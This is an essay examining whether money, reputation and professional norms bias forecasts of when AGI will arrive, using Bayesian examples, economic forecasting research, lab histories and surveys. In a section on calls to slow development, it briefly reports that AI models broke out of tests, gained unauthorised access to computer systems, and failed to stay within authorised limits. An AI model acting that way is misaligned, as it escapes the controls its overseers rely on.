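Suppose all three premises are true of some speaker, who then says that AGI is coming soon. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much this should change a listener's mind. Let $H$ be the claim that AGI will arrive soon (by some fixed date) and $S$ the event that the speaker says so. Then

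$$P(H \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(S \mid H)\,P(H) + P(S \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

The listener starts out giving $H$ a probability of 20%. The speaker has some evidence that the listener lacks, so he is more likely to say "soon" if it is true, but he also gains from saying it. Say that he would do so with probability 0.9 if AGI is coming soon and 0.6 if it isn't. After hearing him, the listener should think

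$$P(H \mid S) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.66} \approx 27\%$$

Now take a speaker with the opposite incentive, perhaps someone whose colleagues would laugh at her. She says "soon" with probability 0.5 if it is true and only 0.1 if it is false. If she says it anyway, the listener's probability should rise much further:

$$P(H \mid S) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.10}{0.18} \approx 56\%$$

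The same calculation works when a speaker doesn't say "soon". All of these numbers are invented.

| Speaker gains from saying AGI is | Says "soon" if true | Says "soon" if false | Listener's probability after "soon" | Listener's probability otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| far | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% | 12% |

Suppose a listener thought laboratory executives were reluctant to predict early dates, and Taylor convinces him that they gain from doing so. His probability that AGI will come soon should fall from 56% to 27%, but not below 20%, which is what it would have been if the executives had never spoken. An incentive weakens testimony and, if strong enough, makes it worthless. If the executives would say "soon" with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true, he should stay at 20%.

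Hearing a speaker say "soon" is evidence against short timelines only if the speaker is more likely to say it when it is false than when it is true. That could be the case, since a failing project may need an exciting date more than one that is going well. If we swap the numbers, to 0.6 if true and 0.9 if false, the listener's probability of short timelines should fall to about 14%. But the claim that speakers are more likely to say "soon" when it is false is much stranger than the claim that people like money and status, and Taylor's premises give no reason to believe it.

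The last column shows that an incentive also makes some statements more informative. If someone who would gain from an early date declines to give one, the listener's probability should fall from 20% to 6%. So a company founder who says AGI is far off deserves more attention than a professor who says the same and would lose standing by saying otherwise.

The number of speakers also matters. If five speakers like the first one reach their views independently and all say "soon", the listener's probability should rise to about 65%, even though each speaker is biased. If four of them are only repeating the fifth, it should stay at 27%. AI researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so in practice they would fall between these two cases. The listener could also be wrong about how strong the incentive is, and he would then make the same mistake about all five speakers.

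All of this applies when a listener has to take the speaker's word. If the speaker gives reasons, the listener can check them, and the speaker's motives matter less. One reader of Taylor's essay agreed that the incentive exists and thought its effect was quite strong in practice, but still put significant probability on short timelines. That reader declined to give reasons because they were too complicated to convey. This position is consistent, since someone can discount other people's testimony and still find the underlying evidence persuasive. But without the reasons, other people have only that reader's testimony, and they have the same grounds for discounting it.

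### Could someone have written the opposite essay?

Alexander's main objection was that Taylor could have written an equally compelling essay to prove a bias towards long timelines, or towards almost anything else. He compared her essay to one that calls the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and campaign advertising lead many Americans to support it. Those influences could be real, but the essay would hardly count as political analysis if it never mentioned the similar influences on Republicans or tried to estimate which were larger.

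He also put the objection in terms of Bayes' rule. We shouldn't change our minds based on evidence we would have seen whether or not the claim was true. If a clever writer could produce a persuasive essay about bias towards short timelines even when the overall bias was towards long ones, then the essay's existence is almost no evidence of which way the overall bias runs.

Taylor replied that she couldn't have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines without lying, and perhaps not even then. She also compared the dispute to a court case, where judges hear both sides even though a lawyer can argue for anything, because some cases turn out to be stronger than others. She accepted that there was reason to expect some distortion in favour of mainstream opinions, which at the time included fairly long timelines. She said this distortion can be modelled along with the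 others.

The first answer isn't very convincing. People who are sure of a conclusion are usually bad at judging how strong the case against it could be, and other participants sketched the opposite case in the same discussion. Her comparison with a court is better, because a pressure towards early dates still exists even if someone later finds one towards late dates. But courts hear both sides before they reach a verdict, and "scam" sounds like a verdict. Another participant worried that if people only write about the other side's manipulation, each side will have its own essays and nobody will be persuaded.

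Taylor's proposal to model the distortions one by one is sensible, and it also shows what is missing from the a priori argument. Let $d$ be the number of years by which a stated date is later than the date the evidence supports, and let each $p$ be the effect of one pressure. If the effects simply add up,

$$d = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

Taylor's premises give a reason to think that $p_1$, the effect of money and importance, is negative, meaning it makes dates earlier. They don't establish the size of that effect or anything about the other terms, so all three premises can be true whether a researcher's stated date is too early or too late. If money makes her date three years earlier and fear of ridicule makes it eight years later, her stated date will be five years too late. If the sizes are reversed, it will be five years too early.

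Real pressures may not simply add up. For example, a researcher who is terrified of looking foolish might not respond to money at all. The sizes of the pressures could also change over time. One commenter suspected that people are too optimistic about AGI when there is a lot of hype and not optimistic enough when there is little, in which case $d$ could change sign within a few years. Alexander thought a structured attempt to compare the biases would be pretty helpful, and suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

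### Too short compared with what?

Even a complete list of pressures, with the size of each, would not show what date the evidence supports. Taylor acknowledged that she would have published a substantially different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for AGI coming soon had merit. Her conclusion therefore depended on a technical judgement she had already made. A reader who disagreed with that judgement could accept everything she said about incentives and still expect AGI soon.

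A disagreement about a preliminary forecasting model shows what that judgement involved. The model, which Taylor defended, compared the training of a human-level AI with that of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It gave a 99% probability that the human-level AI would need over 10,000 times as many lifetimes of experience as AlphaZero needed games. A critic put this probability at about 50%, with perhaps a 5 to 10% chance that the AI would need many fewer lifetimes than AlphaZero needed games. He thought most of the disagreement about timelines came from this one number, which the model's documentation described as mostly guesswork. Taylor replied that acting strategically in the world over about a month is much harder to learn than playing a single game of Go.

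Studying how much training different tasks require would help settle that disagreement. The two of them gave their reasons openly, so finding out who paid them wouldn't help.

### Six years later

One participant in the 2019 discussion, who worked on practical applications of deep learning, expected a public backlash that would cut research funding. About six years later, the same person admitted in the thread to having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic impact. The participant wrote that the AI boosters, "whatever their incentives", had been "directionally correct in 2019" in thinking that people underrated AI, but added that the boosters had also made some bad arguments and that "AGI" was perhaps the wrong word for what they were describing.

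Taylor agreed that the boosters had been directionally correct. She said she had underestimated AI progress and Christiano had got it about right. She recalled that around 2017 many people near her were predicting AGI in 20 years, by which they meant a system that would soon afterwards improve itself explosively and take over. But she still doesn't expect such a system by 2037. She also thinks the meaning of "AGI" has become so confused that people who now say it is here, or nearly here, aren't confirming the prediction she had argued against.

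The boosters may have been biased even though they were right. Someone who always says AGI is coming soon will be right whenever it is, and in the invented example the speaker who gains from early dates is more likely to give a correct early warning (0.9) than the one who fears ridicule (0.5). The boosters' correct claim was also about how important AI would become, which is easier to check than a date for AGI. But anyone who concluded from the boosters' incentives in 2019 that AI must be overrated would have revised their view in the wrong direction.

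## Who gains money or influence from which forecast?

Taylor showed at most that one pressure pushes stated dates earlier. To work out the net effect of all the pressures, we need to know who else could gain money or influence, which forecasts they would gain it from, and whether they actually get it.

### What each group stands to gain

| Group | Forecast that pays | How it pays | Reason to say something else |
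|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | AGI within a few years | Investment, recruits, access to governments | Regulation, liability, public alarm |
| Their investors | AGI before they want to sell | Higher share prices | A date near enough to alarm governments could lower prices |
| Safety nonprofits | AGI soon, but late enough for their work to help | Donations, a hearing from ministers | Embarrassment if the date passes |
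| University researchers | Useful results within the grant, AGI far off | Grants, promotion | A bold near date can win a very large grant |
| Critics and builders of rival methods | Current methods will fail | Books, talks, money for the alternative | The alternative might be the quick route to AGI |

The laboratories look like the easiest case. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI raised the largest funding round ever by a private technology start-up despite doubts about whether AGI is feasible. The paper's explanation is that a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified time holds investors' interest for longer than ordinary hype, because nobody can check it. A vague definition of AGI also helps, since each investor can imagine a different use for it.

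This differs somewhat from the incentive argument. If promises that can't be checked bring in the most money, a laboratory should want excitement about AGI but say as little as possible about when it will arrive, because a forecast of 2028 can be proved wrong in 2028. The paper is also theoretical and doesn't measure how much investment the promise brings in. OpenAI was selling a very popular product at the time, and investors may have been paying for that.

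Companies may also gain influence over regulation. The essay *AGI Hype* argues that laws aimed at AGI suit the industry better than laws aimed at the systems it sells today. If AGI never comes, companies will have escaped rules on copyright, transparency and market power. If it does come, the effect on them is unclear. But alarm about AGI could lead to licensing or a ban on training larger models, which would hurt a laboratory far more than a transparency rule. *AGI Hype* replies that governments see AGI as a strategic asset and put safety second. It concedes that nobody can present evidence of what executives intend.

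Some laboratory staff may be playing AGI down in public. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports a claim by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. Coxon is only one witness, and he was talking about danger rather than when AGI will arrive, but his claim is the opposite of what the incentive argument would lead us to expect.

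A contract can give two companies opposing interests in the same forecast. For some years Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain if AGI arrived early and Microsoft if it arrived late. *AGI Hype* notes that the agreement reportedly defined AGI by the profits it would make, so any dispute over whether it had arrived could at least refer to a figure.

Evidence about investors and industry specialists is hard to interpret, because a gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts can't be used to measure the insiders' financial interest. The investment newsletter post *How fast is AI going to develop?* describes a study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The AI specialists expected the most economic growth from AI, which the post attributes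 partly to "talking your own book", or promoting what one has a stake in. They also thought rapid progress by 2030 somewhat more likely than the superforecasters did, but so did the public, most of whom have no such stake. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI itself, superforecasters gave slightly earlier dates than experts.

Safety nonprofits depend on a few large donors, some of whom have invested in AI laboratories. Jaan Tallinn, whose wealth supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A donor in that position gets richer when investors expect AGI soon, and can then give more away, even if he would much prefer AGI to come late. Short forecasts could therefore increase safety budgets even if nobody exaggerates. Finding out whether organisations with shorter forecasts win more grants would require data on rejected applications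 as well as successful ones.

Critics such as Gary Marcus, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna sell books too, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had a bestseller in 2025 warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. Publishers seem happy to pay for strong claims in either direction. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that uses a different approach from large language models, so he gains if investors think those models are a dead end. He doesn't necessarily gain from a late date for AGI. He could probably raise more money by saying that his own method will get there in three years, but he says about ten.

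### Two ten-year promises

The two public projects that Taylor cited show what can happen when a near date does attract money.

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers designed for artificial intelligence. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* describes the goal as operating systems that would find out what the user wanted and then do it. The planners' target was a machine capable of 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who had conceived the project, led the research.

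Japan spent about $400 million on the project, according to a *New York Times* article from June 1992 that Watkins reproduces. Governments and companies elsewhere spent more. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, predicted that the project would largely succeed and that the United States would fall behind without a comparable effort. The US Defense Department then put about $1 billion into its own programme over a decade, a group of American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, and Britain began a programme as well. The Japanese planners weren't aiming to make commercial products, but foreign researchers could still present the project to their own governments as an economic threat, so a forecast can evidently bring money to people who didn't make it.

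By 1992 the project had produced working parallel computers and trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. But ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few people wanted the specialised ones, and the government offered the software free to anyone. Fuchi remarked that critics who had once called the project reckless were now complaining that it had missed its grand goals. The ministry started another computing programme, Fuchi became a professor at the University of Tokyo in 1993, and Feigenbaum shared the 1994 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for his work on large AI systems.

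In a 2009 talk Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, made the even bolder claim that scientists could build a model of a human brain within ten years. His Human Brain Project grew out of that claim. In January 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of two research "flagships", each with an expected budget of about €1 billion over a decade. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists threatened to boycott it in an open letter that criticised its narrow scientific aims and how it was run. Hundreds more later signed. After a mediator's critical report in 2015, a larger board replaced the three-man executive committee on which Markram sat, and the project shifted towards shared data and computing tools. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases and a research platform but did not simulate a human brain. Markram lost control of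 the European project but kept running a separate one with Swiss government money until the end of 2024.

Both projects promised results in ten years and were funded for ten years, which suggests that the length of the grant had some influence on the promised date. The penalties came long after the money and hurt the projects more than their leaders' careers, so neither case would do much to discourage someone from making another ten-year promise.

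However, Taylor picked these cases because they failed. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year, $3 billion effort. Its leaders had just as much reason to promise quick results, and they finished two years early. We also don't know whether the promised dates won the funding, because nobody has compared the successful proposals with rival ones that promised less. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, adds that AI insiders and developers wrote most of the histories of the field, so people with a stake in it have shaped even the record of which promises failed.

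### What pays an economic forecaster

Economists have better data on this problem. They have thousands of dated forecasts, they know who employed the forecasters, and they can check the forecasts against figures the government publishes every year.

Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, wanted to explain why economic forecasters disagree so much. The average of their published forecasts is more accurate than almost any individual's, and anyone can look it up, so a forecaster who cared only about accuracy could just repeat it. In their model, employers also pay for the publicity that comes from having made the best forecast of the year, and forecasters who tie for first place have to share it. Suppose outcome $x$ has probability $f(x)$, $n(x)$ people forecast it, and the publicity is worth $P$. Each of them can then expect to earn

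$$\frac{P f(x)}{n(x)}$$

from publicity. A likely outcome is worth little if everyone has forecast it, so people move to less crowded numbers until all the numbers pay equally. If only publicity matters and there are $N$ forecasters, they stop moving when $n(x) = N f(x)$. So if all of them agree that there is a 10% chance of zero growth, 10% of them will forecast zero growth, even though none of them thinks it the likeliest outcome.

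To test the model, Laster and colleagues used 1,197 forecasts of US economic growth that a newsletter had published between 1976 and 1995. They expected independent consultants to care most about publicity, and industrial companies, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning, to care least. On average, the consultants' forecasts differed from the consensus by 0.82 percentage points and the companies' by 0.37. The forecaster's type of employer explained about 10% of the variation in distance from the consensus, but less than 1% of the variation in direction.

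That second figure doesn't fit the incentive argument well. A wish for publicity makes forecasts more extreme, but equally so in both directions. Among AGI forecasters, it would lead some to say 2027 and others to say 2100, even if they all privately held the same probability distribution.

*Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* documents that individual forecasters revise their forecasts too much, including those who don't call themselves professionals. The latter presumably have few clients to impress, so ordinary overconfidence, rather than a wish for publicity, could account for some of what looks like strategy.

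Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows that managers who worry about their standing can rationally copy other managers and ignore their own information. In the paper's model, well-informed managers tend to receive the same information, so a manager who disagrees with the one who decided before looks badly informed.

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) compares reputation with contests as incentives for forecasters, and *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) puts both into one model. We can illustrate the model with invented AGI dates. Everyone knows that the public estimate is 2045. A researcher has private evidence pointing to 2035 and thinks it is as reliable as the public estimate, so her honest forecast is 2040.

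Her audience will eventually judge her by how close her private evidence was to the truth. If she says 2040 and they think she is honest, they will infer that her evidence pointed to 2035. But she expects the truth to be 2040, so she wants them to think her evidence pointed there. An honest person with that evidence would split the difference between 2040 and 2045, so she says 2042.5.

In a contest where only the closest forecaster wins, she would move away from the crowd instead. Her forecast is

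$$f = (1-\alpha)\mu + \alpha s$$

where $\mu$ is the public estimate, $s$ is what her private evidence points to and $\alpha$ is the weight she gives it. Honesty requires $\alpha = 0.5$ here. In a pure contest the model gives $\alpha = (\sqrt{5}-1)/2 \approx 0.62$, and she says 2039.

Neither pressure favours early dates in general. If her evidence had pointed to 2055, her honest forecast would have been 2050, and concern for her reputation would have led her to give an earlier date. An audience that understands her motives will also stop trusting the exact year, so she can credibly tell them only whether AGI will come sooner or later than they think.

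When Marinovic and colleagues fitted the model to growth forecasts from 1972 to 2004, forecasters gave their private information a weight of about 0.27, twice the 0.13 that honest forecasting required. Competition seemed to matter more than caution. In the model, though, forecasts lean consistently in one direction only if someone rewards optimism or pessimism for its own sake. Stock analysts can face such rewards because their employers may want business from the companies they assess. Marinovic and colleagues cite a finding that analysts with a record of optimism have more successful careers than equally accurate colleagues, and another that the bias shrinks when more analysts compete. Laster and colleagues mention a similar result for exchange rates, where forecasts leaned towards whatever would help the forecaster's employer. These findings support the incentive argument better than anything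 in the 2019 exchange.

Heads of AI companies resemble those analysts fairly closely. Most AI researchers don't, but they read the same papers as one another, and *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts more copying when experts' information overlaps. It also predicts less copying among people whose reputations are already high, so a famous professor can probably name an unusual date more safely than a PhD student can.

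The main difference from economic growth forecasts is that most AGI forecasts can't be checked for a long time. A growth forecaster learns within about a year whether she was right, while a researcher who predicts AGI in 2060 may be dead before anyone can check. In the model of Marinovic and colleagues, forecasters who care only about reputation and never face the outcome repeat the consensus. An AGI forecast also gets publicity when it is made, whether or not it turns out to be right. Someone who predicts 2028 will have to answer for it much sooner than someone who predicts 2060, which gives cautious people a reason to prefer late dates that has nothing to do with evidence.

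Uncertainty about AGI might reduce the distortion, since it is harder to hide behind the consensus view when there is no firm consensus. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reporting for the sake of their reputations were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain.

Anonymity may help less than one would hope. Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts were even more spread out in an anonymous survey than in a signed one. Industry experts say that forecasters often give anonymous surveys the same numbers they have prepared for the public. A researcher with a well-known timeline could easily do the same in an AI Impacts survey.

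### People who left

When someone leaves an AI laboratory, their AGI forecast should move later if the laboratory's money was making it too early, or earlier if the employer was holding them back from giving earlier dates.

Most of the change in Geoffrey Hinton's AI forecast was public before he left Google. In March 2023, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less. He resigned in May so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. That week he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and he then gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

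Daniel Kokotajlo's AGI forecast hardly changed when he left OpenAI in April 2024. In a LessWrong discussion in November 2023, he had given a median of about four years, or 2027, for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Two months after leaving, he told the *New York Times* that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him vested shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. In May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take such shares back.

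His refusal is strong evidence that his concerns about OpenAI were sincere. It is weaker evidence about his timelines, because he had been free to publish those while he worked there. His later behaviour is better evidence about them. He went on to run a nonprofit whose best-known publication is called *AI 2027*, which gives the organisation an obvious reason not to move the date, yet his median has since moved to 2030.

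Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his first shares would have vested. (The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) gives his time at the lab as three years, but Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* makes clear that this includes his time at OpenAI.) Coxon told Mills that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which would presumably lose value if his warning led to a halt in AI development.

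He wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He was describing what other people think is possible, and he gave no probability. He also gave no date for AGI that we could compare with an earlier one, so his case can't show whether Anthropic's money had affected his timeline.

The departures that people hear about come mostly from researchers who think AGI is both near and dangerous. A researcher who decides that AGI is 30 years away may also leave a laboratory, perhaps for a university, but it won't make the news, and one who thinks AGI is near and harmless has little reason to leave. Ten more publicised departures would therefore be weak evidence of the average opinion among those who remain. Leaving can also bring attention. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the day after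 he posted it, which is more than most researchers get in a lifetime. This doesn't make him insincere, but leaving replaced his old incentives with new ones.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026).

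Amodei and Altman may well be sincere, because they are asking for something that would cost their companies money. Both companies compete by releasing better models sooner. OpenAI has also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it planned to release in October, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Coxon, who accuses both companies of acting irresponsibly and has no reason to flatter their leaders, also says the fear inside them is real.

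Self-interest could also explain the same events. Telling investors that a product is almost too powerful to release is good advertising. Rules that require resident evaluators are a small expense for Anthropic but a large one for a start-up, and a coordinated slowdown would keep today's leaders ahead. Calling for a joint slowdown also requires no sacrifice until everyone agrees. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped a more demanding promise, to pause on its own if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026).

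OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is better evidence of sincerity than the essay or Altman's endorsement, because OpenAI gave up the release regardless of what its rivals did. But by then both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of tests or gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Mint notes, so a cautious lawyer might have recommended the same decision. The decision also has little to do with timelines, since someone who expects AGI in 2045 could still want to delay a model that ignores its limits today.

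The sincere and cynical explanations predict different behaviour if other companies refuse to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg has already implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, while pointing to Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026). If others do refuse, executives who mainly want publicity or favourable rules would keep making speeches but stick to their release schedules, while those who believe their own warnings should sometimes hold a model back even as a competitor overtakes them.

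## Is it disreputable among machine-learning researchers to expect AGI soon?

Most machine-learning researchers don't run a company or answer to investors, so if they say something foolish about AGI, they mainly risk their colleagues' respect. Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote in a 2019 reply to Taylor that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype. She said many of them, especially those who had lived through the "AI winters", regarded long timelines as more respectable because they feared that the field would lose credibility and funding if the hype collapsed.

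Surveys from before 2020 support her on what researchers believed, since their combined forecasts put human-level AI at around 2060 or later. But a view can be common without anyone losing respect for rejecting it. There was a norm only if researchers who expected AGI sooner had to hide that view or were penalised for stating it.

### How the AI winters could have produced a norm

An AI winter is a period in which AI funding and interest collapse after a boom. Historians usually count two. Early researchers promised a great deal. Herbert Simon, for example, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's research council that the field had not delivered what it promised, and Britain then stopped funding AI at all but a few universities. The US Defense Department's research agency also cut its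 support in the mid-1970s.

Funding for AI returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and with the race against Japan's Fifth Generation project. Researchers at a 1984 meeting warned of an "AI winter" while the boom was still going. Around 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and the US military again cut its AI funding.

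Both winters also hurt researchers who had promised nothing. Suppose that a researcher gains $g$ by promising AGI soon, that her promise raises the chance of a winter by $q$, and that a winter would cost each of the field's $N$ researchers $L$. The promise pays for her if

$$g > qL$$

but it pays for the field as a whole only if

$$g > NqL$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 5,000 researchers would lose \$200,000 and that her promise raises the risk of this by one in 100,000. Her own expected loss is then \$2 and the field's is \$10,000, so a promise that brings her \$5,000 is good for her and bad for the field. Her colleagues therefore have a reason to discourage such promises, and thinking less of people who make them takes little effort.

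A norm like this would also penalise people who are right. A promise does damage only if it fails, but colleagues can't wait 20 years to find out, so they would disapprove of a well-supported forecast that AGI is near as well as a reckless one.

The AI winters are also evidence against short timelines, which complicates Krakovna's explanation. A researcher who has watched two booms collapse has good reason to doubt the third, and would give the same late date in private as in public. At a conference, she would say the same thing as a researcher who is afraid of looking like a salesman.

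Writing from the period suggests that the second AI winter left some embarrassment among researchers. John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* in 2005 that at the low point some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". That same year Nils Nilsson, one of the field's pioneers, argued in his essay *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* that the field should take that goal seriously. Neither was writing about when it would be reached, but researchers who avoid the name of their own field are unlikely to predict publicly that it will soon produce human-level AI.

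### What her four examples say now

Krakovna linked to statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. All four were working in the field during the second AI winter or its aftermath, and three have since publicly changed their minds.

In December 2018 VentureBeat reported that Hinton and Demis Hassabis agreed AGI was nowhere close. In August 2025 Hinton told an industry conference that 5 to 20 years was a reasonable bet, much the same range he gave when he left Google. LeCun's estimate has gone from decades to about ten years. Bengio wrote in 2023 that he had previously expected human-level AI to take decades to a century, but now estimated 5 to 20 years. In October 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the major dangers might be five to ten years away, but that people should prepare in case they were only three years away.

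Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's AI laboratory, hasn't changed his view nearly as much. In 2018 he gave 2200 as his date for AGI. Every January he publishes a scorecard of his technology predictions, and in the 2026 edition he still argued that people overestimate how quickly robots and language models will change the world.

These changes count somewhat against the idea that the first three were hiding short timelines in 2018. The long timeline that Hinton says he used to hold fits what he said in public at the time, so unless he misremembers, he was stating his real view. Bengio, however, has written that researchers find it hard to accept that their own work might be dangerous, and that he avoided the subject for years partly because he wanted to feel good about what he did. That would be a bias in his beliefs that didn't depend on what his colleagues thought of him. It also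 complicates Taylor's argument, because the wish to do important work can conflict with the wish to do harmless work.

None of the three seems to have lost much standing by changing his mind. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, for much older work. But all three were already famous, so their experience can't show what would have happened to a PhD student who did the same.

The journalist Martin Ford came closer to measuring reluctance. For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) he interviewed 23 prominent AI figures, including all four of Krakovna's examples, and asked each for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of AGI. Eighteen answered, with an average of 2099, but sixteen of them would do so only anonymously. The other two, Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, gave the latest date and the earliest (2029) respectively, and both were already well known for those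 opinions. If only early dates had been embarrassing, people with late dates should have been willing to be named, but only Brooks was. This group seems to have been reluctant to give any year publicly.

### Were the sceptics punished instead?

Taylor had argued that AI researchers instead punish people who say the field is overpromising. Her examples were Hubert Dreyfus in the 1960s and Gary Marcus in 2018.

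In 1965 Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation. He argued that early successes had misled AI researchers about how far they could go, as early successes had once misled the alchemists. He later recalled that colleagues who worked on AI didn't dare be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, said that he made a point of eating with Dreyfus because he thought the colleagues' behaviour was no way to treat a human being. Seymour Papert, who helped lead MIT's AI work, replied in a long memo, where he called Dreyfus's case a "budget of fallacies".

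This is good evidence of a norm, since whom people eat lunch with has nothing to do with the merits of an argument. But it dates from before the first AI winter, when the field was young and confident and had not yet faced the consequences of its promises. Optimists could have set the norm in 1965 and pessimists in 1995, in which case Taylor and Krakovna would each be right about a different decade. Dreyfus had also compared his colleagues to alchemists, which they could have resented whatever they thought about timelines.

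In January 2018, Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published a critique listing ten limits of deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. Several leading researchers replied harshly. LeCun wrote that year that Marcus had made exactly zero valuable recommendations.

LeCun was himself saying that human-level AI was decades away, so he can hardly have been punishing Marcus for long timelines. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had also criticised Marcus, said he objected to Marcus's claim to have made the criticisms first, not to the message. Lipton's record supports this. In his first year as a professor, he co-wrote a widely read 2018 paper about exaggeration and sloppy reasoning in machine-learning research and complained to the press about hype. The quarrel with Marcus was about credit, manners and the value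 of a method, so it is weak evidence of a norm against saying that AGI is far off.

### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

Both sides have plenty of anecdotes like these. Researchers can get better evidence from a survey that asks people for their own opinions and for a guess at their colleagues' answers. If a norm discourages people from voicing a common opinion, respondents should underestimate how common it is.

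*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released. Respondents rated their agreement with a series of statements on a four-point scale with no neutral option, then guessed what share of active researchers would agree, choosing from five ranges between 0–20% and 80–100%. Of the 480 people who finished, 327 were in the target group, researchers with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Those 327 were about 5% of everyone eligible.

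| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess | Agreed minus guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI's potential, benefits and risks should be a significant priority | 58% | 56% | +2 |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% | +16 |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% | −1 |
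| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% | −30 |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% | +14 |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% | +19 |

Researchers judged their colleagues' views almost perfectly on the two statements that mention AGI by name. Michael and colleagues conclude that AGI was controversial and that the community knew it. This finding does not fit pluralistic ignorance. A researcher who kept quiet because she thought nobody else took AGI seriously would have been wrong, but few researchers seem to have believed that about their colleagues.

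The good guesses are a little less impressive than they look. Michael and colleagues scored each range at its midpoint, so a crowd choosing ranges at random would have produced an average of

$$\frac{10+30+50+70+90}{5} = 50\%$$

and would have missed the two AGI results by only seven or eight points. People who have no idea what their colleagues think tend to guess near the middle, and on these statements the truth was near the middle too.

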